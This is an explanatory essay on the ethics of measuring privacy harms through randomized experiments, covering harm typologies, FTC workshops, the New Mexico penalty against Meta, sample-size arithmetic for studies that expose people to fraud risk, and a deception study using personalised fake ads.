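# Measuring privacy harms by experiment: the ethics of testing on the people who may be harmed

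## What a privacy harm is and why regulators want to measure it

A privacy harm is a setback that a person suffers because someone has collected, exposed or used information about them. Regulators, courts and companies all have reasons to measure these harms. The strongest evidence of cause and effect comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to undergo a data practice or not, then compare the two groups. This raises an ethical problem, because an experiment that subjects people to a harmful practice may cause the harm it is meant to measure.

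The leak of patient records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, shows the kinds of harm there are to measure. In October 2020 someone holding the stolen files demanded money from the company and then from the patients themselves. Have I Been Pwned's *Vastaamo Data Breach*, an entry in an online register of leaks, dates the intrusion to late 2018 or early 2019 and lists names, social security numbers and notes on therapy sessions among the contents. Digital Watch's *Finnish data breach exposed thousands of patients* puts the number of patients at around 33,000 and reports that one of them, Meri-Tuuli Auer, felt intense fear on learning that strangers could read the records online. At the trial of the man accused of the extortion, a lawyer for the victims said that families had contacted her firm about relatives who took their own lives after the records appeared, according to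 a Finnish news report relayed by Dissent (2024) in *Vastaamo victims' lawyer*.

Auer's fear is easy to trace to the leak because the fear was about the leak. Victim Support Finland's *A data breach is always a shock, but help is available* describes the same reaction in general terms: not knowing where the notes might end up adds to anxiety and anger. The deaths are harder to trace to the leak. People in psychotherapy already have a higher risk of suicide than the general population, the extortion came during a pandemic, and nobody can observe what would have happened to these patients had their files stayed private. Even a count of every death among the 33,000 would therefore not show how many the leak had caused.

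That missing comparison is part of what the word "harm" means. *Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2022) uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's test, under which an intrusion harms people if it leaves their interests in a worse state than they would otherwise have been in. Any claim about harm is therefore also a claim about what would have happened without the intrusion.

### Subjective and objective harm

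*The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (Calo, 2010) sorts the great majority of privacy harms into two categories. Subjective harm is the unwanted sense of being watched, and the anxiety, embarrassment or fear that comes with it. Objective harm is the use of information about people against them, when they did not expect the use or had no real choice about it. Examples are identity theft and a neighbour's low opinion based on gossip. Calo, a legal scholar, compares the two categories to assault and battery in tort law. Assault is the apprehension of an unwanted touch, battery is the touch itself, and either can happen without the other. At Vastaamo, the patients' dread was subjective harm, and the extortionist's use of their therapy notes against them was objective harm.

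Both kinds of harm can occur without anyone looking at anything. Subjective harm requires only that people believe they are being watched. Calo cites a study in which shoppers buying embarrassing products felt more discomfort when a dummy camera pointed at the till. Software alone can cause objective harm, as when a data-matching program wrongly flags a traveller for the US no-fly list.

Calo accepts some odd results of this account. If a thief has taken files but not yet used them, and the people in the files don't know, then nobody has suffered a privacy harm. There is only a risk of one, and Calo thinks a risk of harm should no more count as harm than a risk of burning counts as a burn. On this view, a Vastaamo patient who didn't know about the intrusion, and whose file the thief had not yet used, was unharmed until the autumn of 2020. A letter telling customers about a breach, however,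 causes subjective harm. Calo concedes this but defends notification laws because they deter careless companies and help people protect themselves. Anyone designing a study faces the same problem, since telling people about an exposure can itself hurt them.

Calo also proposes estimating the size of a subjective harm by multiplying how averse people are to the observation by how much observation there is. As an illustration, people may mind street cameras only a little, say 2 on a scale of 10, but if the cameras are everywhere and someone stores the footage, the extent is 10 and the product is large. Using this rule requires measuring how averse people are, and multiplying is itself a guess about psychology that researchers could test.

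### A wider typology

Citron and Solove define privacy harm more broadly, with seven types: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship. For example, a stalker who finds someone's home address can do physical harm, and an employer who learns of an employee's disability and fires them does discrimination harm. Psychological harm covers emotional distress and what Citron and Solove call disturbance, which is the loss of time and attention to things like spam calls.

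The six autonomy harms are less familiar. Coercion and manipulation both interfere with a person's choices. According to *Privacy Harms*, an Open University course text, manipulation differs from ordinary persuasion because it is covert, exploits a weakness and works against the person's interests. Failure to inform, thwarted expectations and lack of control all concern what people can know and decide about their own data. Chilling effects occur when people hold back from speaking or acting because they think someone may be monitoring them.

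Suppose a social media platform uses what it knows about its users to choose what appears in their feeds, and the choice lowers their mood or keeps them scrolling longer than they would like. Under Citron and Solove's typology, this could be manipulation, emotional distress and a failure to inform all at once. Calo would be more careful about calling it a privacy harm, because he draws a boundary around the term partly to notice when some other value, such as autonomy, is really at stake. The disagreement matters to a lawyer choosing a cause of action, but much less to an experimenter, who would measure users' moods and the hours they spend scrolling either way.

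The harms people report when asked fall at the intangible end of both schemes. Chapman, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Legal Lens*, surveyed American adults online and analysed 369 privacy incidents that 151 of them described. The most common harm was what the researchers called loss of psychological safety, which includes worry about what might happen next, distrust of technology and a general sense of being unsafe. They treat it as an addition to Citron and Solove's list, but it may be only partly new, since the list already counts fear and anxiety as emotional distress. In about 13 per cent of the reports, people described a feeling of surveillance, and many of them believed their phones were listening to their conversations. Chapman and colleagues think they were probably wrong about how the tracking works, though not about how it felt. In Calo's terms, that feeling is a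 subjective harm whether or not the phones were listening.

### Why courts and the Federal Trade Commission want numbers

American courts have been reluctant to count such feelings. A plaintiff in federal court must show an "injury in fact", and in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) and *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the Supreme Court held that judges may demand concrete injury even where Congress has given people a right to sue. In *Federal Aviation Administration v. Cooper* (2012), where one federal agency had passed a pilot's HIV status to another, the Court decided that emotional distress alone was not "actual damages" under the Privacy Act. Citron and Solove call the resulting case law a mess. They point out that many privacy injuries are small for each person, spread over millions of people, and have consequences that surface later, while judges are used to large, immediate losses to one plaintiff.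 Part of their remedy is to stop requiring proof of harm where a lawsuit exists to deter a practice rather than to compensate a victim. If courts agreed, measuring harm would matter less in those cases.

To call a practice unfair, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In December 2017 the agency held a workshop on what it called informational injury. Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chairman, opened it by arguing that government does the most good when it addresses substantial injuries rather than trivial or hypothetical ones. She also quoted the management saying "what gets measured gets managed" (FTC, 2017).

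Measuring an injury requires knowing when it has occurred, and a panel of five experts could not agree on this. Officials read them an invented story step by step and asked them to raise a hand when they heard an injury (FTC, 2017). In the story, a pharmacy tracks shoppers to decide how to display greeting cards. It then starts to record interest in HIV tests, in aggregate, and sells the figures. A marketing company combines the figures with other data to estimate whether one customer, Carl, has bought a test. It advertises to Carl, then to Carl's friends, and then names Carl in the ads. An insurer raises Carl's rates, and Carl's employer fires him.

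Michelle De Mooy, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, raised a hand at the greeting cards, assuming that nobody had asked Carl's permission. James Cooper, of George Mason University, found the estimate about Carl a close call and was sure of an injury only when the ads named him. Geoffrey Manne, of the International Center for Law and Economics, suspected that anyone who saw an injury earlier than that was generalising from personal experience, and added that a risk of injury is not an injury. Paul Ohm, of Georgetown University, replied that this made no sense and proposed much the same test as Feinberg's, namely whether Carl is worse off than if the conduct had not occurred. The dispute is partly about words and partly about facts, such as whether tracking that shoppers never notice leaves them worse off in any way they would care about. Manne allowed that enough data might settle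 such factual questions.

The FTC held another workshop on the subject on 26 February 2026, citing the growth in data collection since the first. According to Perkins Coie's *FTC Signals Renewed Focus on Quantifying Privacy Harms and Benefits*, Chairman Andrew Ferguson opened with three problems: how to value personal data, how to establish harm when consumers often do not know what companies do with their data, and how to make enforcement decisions that survive in court. Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the agency's consumer protection bureau, closed the day by asking for "empirical evidence of both the injuries and benefits" (Mufarrige, 2026, *Closing Remarks for the Federal Trade Commission's Workshop on Injuries & Benefits*).

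The panellists mostly agreed that the evidence is limited. According to Wiley Rein's *FTC Examines Consumer Injuries and Benefits in the Data-Driven Economy*, they wanted larger and better datasets, more information on deepfakes and data brokers, and long-term studies of how the costs and benefits of targeted advertising fall on different groups. In *Quantifying Injuries & Benefits to Consumers*, Collis presented one of the few existing examples, an experiment in which Facebook has shown no ads to a random 0.5 per cent of its users since 2013. In slides for the same workshop, Cristobal Cheyre of Cornell University called for further field experiments that would cover whole advertising markets.

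Alessandro Acquisti, an economist at MIT, argued that policymakers face a difficult comparison because privacy harms are largely intangible, while the benefits of technology are tangible and easy to measure, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC's "Measuring Consumer Injuries and Benefits" Workshop*. LaMontagne's *The FTC, Consumer Data Collection, and the Future of Online Advertising* adds his reasons, which are that the harms are diffuse and slow to surface, and that people are seldom aware of them. Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave an example of a measurable benefit in a presentation. Some car insurers install devices that record how a customer drives and set the premium accordingly, a practice California forbids. Ben-Shahar assumed a 30 per cent reduction in the state's 4,000 annual road deaths, which would save 1,200 lives. There is no comparable figure for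 the discomfort of drivers who don't want their insurer to know where they have been.

An agency that can quantify the benefit but not the harm is likely to count the harm as zero, or to use a guess that a judge can throw out. Privacy groups made a related complaint in comments published by EPIC (2026), that regulators already assess data injuries too narrowly. But agencies need evidence about causes for benefits as well as harms, because a benefit that is easy to count may still be poorly established. Some of the evidence behind the 30 per cent comes from drivers who had chosen to enrol, and they may have been readier to improve than other drivers.

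Regulators also need evidence about how harm is distributed. Daniel Wood, an FTC economist, used the example of a free service that promises not to share its users' data and then sells it. He measured harm using willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give something up, in this case the privacy of their data. Suppose a thousand people use the service, and its value to them ranges evenly from $0 to $20. If everyone would want $10 for their data, the 500 people who value the service at less than $10 have lost $5 on average, for a total of $2,500. If instead half the users would want $20 and the other half nothing, the average is still $10, but all 500 users who want $20 have lost out, by $10 on average, for a total of $5,000. A study that reports only the average willingness to accept can therefore underestimate the total harm by half.

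### What random assignment adds

In an invented example, a health app has 2,000 users, half of whom are worriers. Without advertising, 40 per cent of the worriers and 10 per cent of the others sleep badly. The app then begins to show ads based on the symptoms people search for, and seeing them adds 5 percentage points to the rate of bad sleep in both groups. Worriers search for symptoms more, so 800 of them see the ads, compared with 200 of the others.

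A researcher who surveys the users will find that 39 per cent of those who saw the ads sleep badly, compared with 16 per cent of those who did not. The difference is 23 points, and most of it has nothing to do with the ads:

observed difference (23) = effect of the ads (5) + difference that would have existed anyway (18)

The researcher sees only the 23. Adjusting for worry would help if the survey measured worry well, but there is always some other trait that nobody thought to ask about. Asking users whether the ads made them sleep worse doesn't solve the problem either, because they would need to know how they would have slept without the ads. And if the harm is covert manipulation, the victims can't report it because they don't know it happened.

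Now suppose a coin toss decides who sees the ads. Because the toss does not depend on who worries, each group of 1,000 will contain about 500 worriers and 500 others. The groups will also be alike, on average, in every trait that nobody measured. In the exposed group, 30 per cent sleep badly, compared with 25 per cent in the control group, the participants who do not see the ads. The control group approximates how the exposed group would have slept without the ads, so the difference of 5 percentage points is the effect of the ads, apart from any chance differences between the groups.

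With groups of this size, the 5-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to about 9 points. Smaller harms require exposing more people, because precision improves only with the square root of the number of participants. To measure a 1-point effect with the same relative precision, the researcher would need 25 times as many people, or 50,000, and would have to show the ads to half of them. This is especially awkward for privacy research, because many privacy harms are, as Citron and Solove say, slight for each person and large only in sum.

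The result is also an average, so a court cannot tell from it which exposed users would have slept well without the ads. A plaintiff can use it to show that the practice does harm, but needs more evidence to show that the practice harmed the plaintiff. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a practice for everyone can use the average directly.

### The ethical rules for experiments on people

Researchers in the United States work under three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979. After the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease, Congress created the commission that wrote the report. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means doing no harm, and also maximizing a study's possible benefits and minimizing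 its possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. Researchers should not, for instance, recruit the poor or the confined merely because they are easy to reach.

Informed consent puts respect for persons into practice by requiring that people agree freely to take part in a study, knowing what it involves and what its risks are. Beneficence requires judging how much risk is acceptable. US research rules do this partly through the idea of minimal risk, meaning a risk no greater than people meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. Studies below that line can qualify for lighter review. The standard is unreliable for privacy because daily life online already includes a great deal of tracking, so a researcher can argue that one more tracker is normal, whether or not the usual amount does harm.

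A committee called a review board, or an institutional review board at US universities, must also approve research on people before it starts, although this requirement does not cover many of the experiments that companies run on their own users. Chapman and colleagues took their survey of privacy incidents through this process. They showed participants a consent page, let them skip any question or leave without losing their pay, and collected no names or IP addresses. At the end they offered everyone the chance to withdraw their answers, and nobody did. The board at the first author's university judged the study exempt from its full requirements. But the participants were recalling harms that someone else had done to them, and a researcher who plans to expose people to a possible harm has much more to justify.

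## Why measuring the harm seems to require causing it

Anyone who wants to run such an experiment has to answer the following argument:

1. Good privacy policy needs estimates of how much harm a data practice causes.
2. Such estimates need random exposure, meaning that chance decides who undergoes the practice.
3. Random exposure imposes the harm on some people.
4. Imposing harm on people to gain knowledge is wrong without their informed consent.
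5. Informed consent changes the harm or removes it.

If all five premises hold, regulators cannot ethically use an experiment to measure the harm they asked about, because an experiment without consent would be wrong and one with consent would measure something else. But some of the premises are much stronger than others, and the last one holds only for some privacy harms.

### Policy without measured injury

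Governments punish companies over personal data without measuring any harm, which is a problem for the claim that good policy needs causal estimates. The largest example is New Mexico's case against Meta, the owner of Facebook. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users without their consent. New Mexico sued in 2021, accusing Meta of lying about who could access users' data and how it handled hate speech and misinformation.

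On 25 September 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its executives misleading. According to *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (Hendrix, 2026), the jurors counted 2.1 million violations, roughly the population of New Mexico, for each of 11 statements that appeared in major news outlets. They counted 1,386,648, an estimate of the state's Facebook users in 2020, for each of 15 statements that Meta made through its own channels.

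11 × 2,100,000 + 15 × 1,386,648 = 43,899,720 violations

State law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, or more than $219 billion in total. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew found that sum warranted but reduced it to $25 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). That is about $570 per violation.

None of these figures is a count of injuries. A New Mexican who has never used Facebook or read what its executives told the press counts 11 times, and a Facebook user counts 26 times. According to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026), Meta's lawyer told the court that the jury had not found that anyone in the state saw or heard the statements, or was harmed by them.

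One can defend this as deterrence, and Citron and Solove would not require proof of harm for that purpose. The state's lawyers wanted a sum large enough to move Meta's share price because they thought nothing smaller would change its behaviour.

An audience count gives a court very little help in choosing the amount of a penalty. Meta argued for at most $3.45 billion, and the statutory maximum was more than sixty times that. The lack of a measured injury may also undo the penalty. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, that the judgment is most vulnerable where it counts violations without proof that a particular person saw a statement or relied on it. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University found it implausible that Meta had done so much financial harm, and asked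 how often the same company can deceive one person. Daryl Lim of Penn State Dickinson Law thought the size alone would not undo the penalty, given how the state wrote its law. Meta says it will appeal, and the courts may still decide that the penalty did not require anyone to measure the harm.

New Mexico's other case against Meta, over harm to children, went differently. On top of the jury's penalty, a judge ordered the company to pay $567 million, including $420 million to treat young people (Fortune, 2026). To fund treatment, a judge needs some idea of how many people need it and how much of that need the company caused. An FTC official weighing an injury against a benefit needs similar information.

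Demanding causal estimates before acting also means missing some real harms. Acquisti (2024), in *The Economics of Privacy at a Crossroads*, gives the example of online campaigns that use personal data to target voters. Such a campaign could change who governs a country, yet it may be impossible to show that it decided a close election. The harder researchers try to avoid false alarms, the more real harms they will dismiss. Tucker (2024), in *The Economics of Privacy*, notes that economists have published a great deal on the costs of privacy regulation and surprisingly little on its benefits. A regulator who waits for rigorous estimates will therefore mostly receive estimates of the costs.

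Regulators don't always need a causal estimate of harm. They can enforce a privacy promise or act on a serious risk without one, but they need one to compensate people or to decide whether a practice does more harm than good.

### Why observation may not be enough

As in the health app example, a comparison without random exposure can mistake an existing difference for an effect. *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (Taylor and Eckles, 2017) describes the same problem among friends, who tend to resemble each other. Two friends may hold the same political opinion even though neither persuaded the other.

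People can learn about causes without experiments, but this is harder when the effect is small. Scientists did not have to make anyone smoke to establish that smoking causes lung cancer, largely because the effect is so large. Smoking multiplies the risk more than tenfold, and it is hard to think of another difference between smokers and non-smokers that could do the same. But suppose that 3 per cent of people whose data a company sells become victims of identity fraud in a year, compared with 2 per cent of everyone else. The sale might have caused the difference, or people who let companies sell their data might also be more likely to reuse passwords.

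Researchers can sometimes avoid causing the harm by studying leaks that have already happened, or by removing an exposure that people already live with. Neither is possible for a practice that no company has yet introduced. When a new practice has a modest effect on each person, its harm is hard to measure without exposing people to it at random.

### How many people a study would harm

When a study randomly exposes thousands of people, a small risk to each of them adds up to harm that the researcher can predict fairly well. This is true even if exposure imposes only a risk of harm on any one participant, which Calo does not count as harm.

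Suppose a company wants to sell its customers' birth dates and past addresses, and a regulator suspects that the sale would raise their yearly rate of identity fraud from 2 to 3 per cent. A researcher proposes to sell the data of a randomly chosen group and leave a control group alone. By the usual standards, the study should have a 5 per cent chance of finding an effect if the sale has none (the significance level) and an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect if it is as large as the regulator suspects (the power).

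Even if the sale did nothing, the two groups would differ a little by luck. With n people in each group, the typical size of that chance difference (its standard error) is √(V/n). Here V is the sum of p(1 − p) for the two fraud rates:

V = 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0487

To meet both standards, the true difference, δ, has to be about 2.8 times the standard error. Of this, 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the other 0.84 ensures that the result clears the threshold four times out of five. Setting δ = 2.8 × √(V/n) and solving for n gives:

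n = 7.85 × V / δ²

With δ = 0.01, that is about 3,800 people per group. Each person in the exposed group has an extra 1 per cent chance of becoming a victim, so the study itself would cause about 38 frauds. In general:

extra victims = n × δ = 7.85 × V / δ

The size of the group grows with 1/δ², while the risk to each person in it shrinks only with δ. What remains is 1/δ, so the smaller the harm, the more victims it takes to detect it. If the sale raised fraud only from 2 to 2.5 per cent, the study would need about 13,800 people per group and would cause about 69 frauds. (Halving δ does not quite quadruple the group or double the victims, because V is also slightly smaller when fewer people are defrauded.)

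Without a study, the practice may still go ahead, with its harms unmeasured. The table compares the number of frauds in the study with the number the same practice would cause each year if it reached ten million people.

| Rise in yearly fraud rate | People per group | Extra frauds in the study | Extra frauds among ten million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 3,800 | 38 | 100,000 |
| 2% to 2.5% | 13,800 | 69 | 50,000 |
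| 2% to 2.1% | 315,000 | 315 | 10,000 |

The study causes one fraud for about every 2,600 that the practice would cause if the effect is the largest, and one for every 32 if it is the smallest. If the rise were about 0.018 percentage points, the researcher would have to expose all ten million people and find another ten million for the control group. At that rate, the practice would cause some 1,750 frauds a year that no experiment on its customers alone could reliably detect.

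The study in the top row, which causes 38 frauds, would prevent 100,000 only if the company would otherwise have sold everyone's data and the regulator acts on the result. If the company would never have sold the data, the study causes 38 frauds and prevents none. If it was about to sell everyone's data anyway, the exposed group loses little by the study and the control group gains, which is why some defenders of company experiments think an untested practice is worse than a test. The study would also have a one-in-five chance of missing the effect despite causing the 38 frauds.

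The researcher also could not identify the 38 people afterwards, because the result is only an average. The exposed group would include about 115 victims, and the researcher would have to compensate all of them to be sure of reaching the right 38.

A better objection to the idea that random exposure imposes harm is that nobody knows beforehand whether the exposure is harmful. Doctors who test a new drug are supposed to be unsure whether it is better than the existing treatment, so patients don't expect to lose by joining. Some privacy studies are like this, such as those of targeted advertising, which might annoy people or save them time. But in the fraud study, the best outcome for an exposed person is that nothing happens.

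### Being harmed and being wronged

Someone who cared only about totals would run the study without asking anyone, because 38 people are far fewer than 100,000. The usual objection is that the 38 did not volunteer to protect the others, and respect for persons forbids a researcher from making that choice for them. The doctors at Tuskegee could also have defended their study by saying that it might one day benefit other patients.

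In practice, however, researchers do impose small burdens on people without asking. Taylor and Eckles cite experiments on discrimination in hiring, which would fail if the researchers first told employers what they were studying. They think deception can be permissible if the study meets all other ethical principles and does not strongly violate the norms of the setting. In these experiments, a manager loses a few minutes reading an application from an invented candidate. A plausible version of the premise would therefore forbid only imposing more than slight harm without consent. This exception is of limited help to privacy researchers, because they would have to know the harm is slight before running the study meant to measure it.

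It is also unclear whether an intrusion with no consequences harms anyone. An essay in the magazine The Point describes a bored hacker on the other side of the world who watches everything you type, including the bad drafts and strange searches. She never uses any of it, you never find out, and your life goes on as it would have otherwise.

On Calo's account, it is hard to see how a hacker who watches you unnoticed harms you, since you feel no unwanted observation and nobody uses the information against you. Calo accepts that there can be privacy violations without privacy harm, and questions whether even a hidden Peeping Tom harms the person he watches. The essay in The Point leans the other way, because people who discover a betrayal are hurt by the betrayal itself, which the discovery only reveals. One could also say that people have an interest in not being watched, which the hacker sets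 back whether or not they notice. On that view, every privacy violation is a harm.

Harm, in Feinberg's sense of ending up worse off, is best kept separate from wrong. Someone wrongs you if they treat you in a way you had a right not to be treated. The hacker wrongs you, and people can agree on this even if they disagree about whether she also harms you. Conversely, an adult who understands the fraud study, freely joins it and then loses money to a thief has been harmed, and has been wronged by the thief but not by the researcher.

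An experiment can detect whether secret observation harms people, but not whether it wrongs them. Suppose a researcher randomly chose a thousand people for a hacker to watch secretly, without affecting their lives, and compared them with a thousand others. The two groups would have the same moods, incomes and friendships, so the experiment would correctly estimate an effect of zero. The hacker and the researcher would still have wronged the people who were watched. A rule requiring consent therefore has to cover secret observation as well as harm, which makes it harder to satisfy.

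### What consent does to the harm

For some privacy harms, consent removes the harm by definition. Calo finds no objective harm where the person understood and agreed to the use of the information. If someone knowingly trades an email address for a chance to win a sweepstake, the marketing emails that follow are not necessarily a privacy harm. Similarly, a covert manipulation is no longer covert once a researcher has explained it to the participants and they have agreed to it.

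Identity fraud is different because consent mostly does not change or remove the harm. Participants in the fraud study would agree to the sale of their data, but not to a thief opening an account in their name. The 38 frauds would still happen and would still be harms, so a researcher could in principle use volunteers to study consequences of this kind.

The estimate might still be off, however. Taylor and Eckles warn that asking for consent can bias the sample and prime participants in ways that undermine or alter the effect. Suppose, for example, that tracking would distress 30 per cent of an app's users and leave the rest indifferent. Half of the first group refuse to join a study of tracking, but only a tenth of the second group do. Of every 100 users, 78 take part, and tracking would distress 15 of them, or 19 per cent. A study of these volunteers would understate the share of users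 distressed by about a third, even with perfect random assignment. Priming could lower the fraud estimate too, since people who have just read a consent form about identity theft may start checking their bank statements.

Drug trials seem to have solved a similar problem by asking patients to agree to receive either the drug or a placebo without knowing which. Privacy studies could similarly ask people to agree that a researcher may or may not watch them.

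Not telling participants which group they are in works fairly well for studying fraud, because a thief's actions don't depend on what the victim believes. But it fails for the unease of being watched. Patients in a drug trial may feel better just because they think they are taking the drug, but both groups hold the same belief, so its effect cancels out when the researcher subtracts one group's results from the other's. In a study of surveillance, the effect of that belief is much of what the researcher wants to measure. If everyone knows that someone may be watching, the control group will feel uneasy too, and the difference between the groups could be close to zero even if both were miserable.

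The researcher could instead tell one group that it is being observed and the other that it is not. This would measure real discomfort, but in people who had agreed to be observed, and for Calo a subjective privacy harm arises from unwanted observation.

A vague consent form does not solve this problem. Calo discusses *De May v. Roberts*, an 1881 Michigan case in which a woman let a friend of the doctor watch her give birth because she thought he was a medical professional. Similarly, participants who agree to "a study of app use" have not agreed to the sale of their addresses.

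### Other differences from a drug trial

A privacy study may face all of the remaining difficulties at once. Medicine shares some of them, since surgeons cannot undo an operation and a vaccine trial can affect people who never joined it.

Nobody can recall leaked data. If patients in a drug trial fall ill, doctors can stop the drug, and the body will usually clear it. If fraud starts to rise in the exposed group, the researcher can stop selling data but cannot retrieve what buyers have already copied. Acquisti points out that information, once revealed, can be reused repeatedly and potentially without end, for purposes that neither party could have predicted. One of his examples is Latice Fisher, a Mississippi woman whom prosecutors charged with second-degree murder in 2017 after a failed pregnancy. They drew heavily on her search history, and she spent time in jail before the case was dropped.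 It would be difficult to write a consent form for a study of search data that warned people of every such risk.

Harm may also occur long after the study has ended. Courts have had trouble with this in data breach lawsuits. *Risk and Anxiety*, by Solove and Citron, describes a case in which thieves reached the financial data of 96,000 customers of a shoe retailer. The court found no harm, because the plaintiff could point only to a possible loss at "some unidentified point in the indefinite future". A researcher with a deadline has much the same problem. Suppose that selling the data raises the fraud rate by one percentage point, but only half of the extra frauds happen before the study closes. The researcher would then need the larger group of 13,800 people to detect a rise of half a point. Those people would eventually suffer about 138 extra frauds, half of them after the study had stopped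 counting.

A participant who consents at 20 may also regret it at 40, when it is too late to withdraw. Tucker cites evidence that people care more about privacy as they get older, and notes that advances in machine learning can let people extract information from old video that nobody foresaw when it was shared.

Bystanders are a further difficulty, because information about one person is often information about others. In Tucker's examples, a photograph taken in a shopping centre can reveal who else was there, and a genetic test reveals something about the customer's relatives. Cambridge Analytica got its data from a researcher whose Facebook personality quiz also collected information on the friends of the people who took it, and those friends had no chance to refuse. Effects on bystanders can also distort the measurement. If selling one customer's data also exposes a spouse in the control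 group, fraud will rise in both groups and the difference between them will understate the harm.

Finally, measuring a privacy harm usually means collecting more private data. To count frauds, the researcher needs bank or credit records for all 7,600 participants, including the 3,800 whose information the study was supposed to leave alone. Taylor and Eckles warn that lasting records can be used in unintended ways that hurt participants, and they advise researchers to keep sensitive data for as short a time as possible. This conflicts with the need to wait for delayed harm, since a researcher who deletes the records after a year cannot count the frauds that happen in the fifth year.

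## Studies that intrude on participants: consent, deception and debriefing

Despite these difficulties, review boards have approved privacy experiments that intrude on people, and researchers have run them. Often these are deception studies, in which the researchers hide or misstate the purpose or the procedure because participants who knew it would behave differently. A deception study normally ends with a debriefing, in which the researchers tell participants what they did and why. How well this protects people depends on the details of the study.

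### An ad that named the participant's partner

*Taking Data Out of Context to Hyper-Personalize Ads* (Hanson, Wei and colleagues, 2020) examines whether people who see their data misused become more careful about sharing further data. The study had two parts, and 305 people completed both. Twenty-five came from Craigslist, a classified ads site, and did the second part in person. The other 280 took part online through Prolific, a website that pays people to join research studies.

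The first part was a five-minute survey, which the researchers described as a study of Americans' demographics, interests and experiences. Participants gave their first name and mobile number and picked a kind of restaurant they might like to visit. To learn the name of each participant's partner without arousing suspicion, the researchers asked how good a colleague, a relative and a partner were with technology. They estimated each participant's town from the internet connection. They also put a fake banner ad for chewing gum in the survey so that an ad in the next survey would not look strange.

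More than a week later, participants began a second survey and received an ad for SUPEReats, a fictitious restaurant booking service. Some saw it as a banner on the first page, and others got it as a text message. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either a generic ad or one containing their first name, town and favourite cuisine, along with their partner's name or the fact that they were single. The researchers then asked about technology use. One question was about the phone's current battery level, so that anyone who had been sent the text would look at their phone and see it.

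The researchers then asked participants 43 increasingly sensitive questions, on topics from voter registration to salary, pornography and home address. Each had a prominent "prefer not to say" option, and the researchers promised not to penalise anyone for using it. They expected people who had seen their own details in an ad to answer fewer questions.

Participants answered 37.1 of the 43 questions on average, and the personalised ad made no significant difference, whether it came as a banner or a text. About 82 per cent said how often they masturbated, and 15 per cent gave their home address.

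This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers analysed only the 177 online participants who had seen the ad and had not suspected at the time that it was part of the study. That left fewer than 50 people in each group, with little chance of detecting anything but a large effect. Hanson and colleagues also suggest that the ad may have made some people cautious and others resigned, so the effects cancelled out. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that participants did not connect the ad with the survey. They blamed Google, Facebook or the restaurant websites they had been visiting, and someone who thinks Google has leaked their data has little reason to hide their salary from a survey. Only one person guessed that the leak came from a survey, and thought a researcher had sold the data to a food company.

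Of the people who got the personalised ad, 53 per cent of the banner group and 44 per cent of the text group said their first reaction had been something like fear, shock or discomfort. Nobody who got the generic ad reported such a reaction. An official who looked only at behaviour would have concluded that the personalised ad had no effect, when about half of the people who got it had suffered what Calo calls a subjective harm.

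How strong the distress was is less clear. The researchers asked about first reactions only after revealing that the ad was fake, so people were remembering a fear that they now knew to be groundless. A standard mood questionnaire, which participants filled in near the start of the second survey and again after the 43 questions, showed no significant effect of personalisation. (Some of those who got a text may have filled it in the first time before looking at their phones.)

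Mood worsened in both groups as participants answered the private questions. The average score for positive feelings, on a scale from 10 to 50, fell by 2.4 points. Half an hour of any survey might do that, and no comparison group skipped the private questions. But if the questions caused the drop, the measurement did more harm on this scale than the exposure did, and it harmed the control group too.

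### Deleted answers and an invented institute

The study's most effective safeguard was that the researchers never saw the answers to the 43 questions. Their software recorded only whether a person had answered each question, and deleted the answers, which could include a home address, when the person submitted the survey. This was possible because the researchers needed to know only whether people disclosed things. The same safeguard would not work in a study of identity fraud, because somebody has to misuse the data for the fraud to occur.

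Hanson and colleagues debriefed everyone who finished the study, in person or on screen, and wrote to those who started the second survey but didn't finish it. But about 165 of the 470 people recruited online for the first survey never started the second. The researchers don't mention debriefing these people, who had also been asked for their own and their partners' names under a false description of the study.

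In an initial round of data collection, the researchers used their university's name, and participants said they had answered partly because they trusted a university. The researchers therefore repeated the study under the name of an invented organisation, the "Institute for Interests and Demographics Research", with its own web domain and consent form. Their review board approved the change, and the results were nearly identical.

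There was a good scientific reason to invent the institute, because most organisations that collect personal data are not universities. But it meant that participants consented without any way of finding out who was asking. Only six participants said they had looked the institute up, while 82.5 per cent agreed that they trusted it because they had found it through Prolific. According to Hanson and colleagues, Prolific does not vet the organisations that post studies there.

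An ethics board's approval is some reassurance, but it doesn't settle whether a study is ethical. Bhalerao, Hamilton and colleagues point out in *Ethical Practices for Security Research with At-Risk Populations* that boards can lack expertise in a particular method or community. An ad containing a person's name and town would probably frighten someone hiding from a violent former partner more than it would frighten most survey participants.

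### Were the partners bystanders?

A bystander is someone who is not a participant in a study but is affected by it or described in its data. The partners were bystanders. The researchers used a trick to collect their names and then put the names in ads, and nobody asked the partners' permission or told them afterwards.

This seems unlikely to have done them much harm, because the researchers used only a first name and showed it only to the person who had supplied it. The main risk was that a partner would see the text message and be as alarmed as the participant was. One man wrote that he felt "immediately concerned for myself and my girlfriend", so at least some of the distress was on the partner's behalf.

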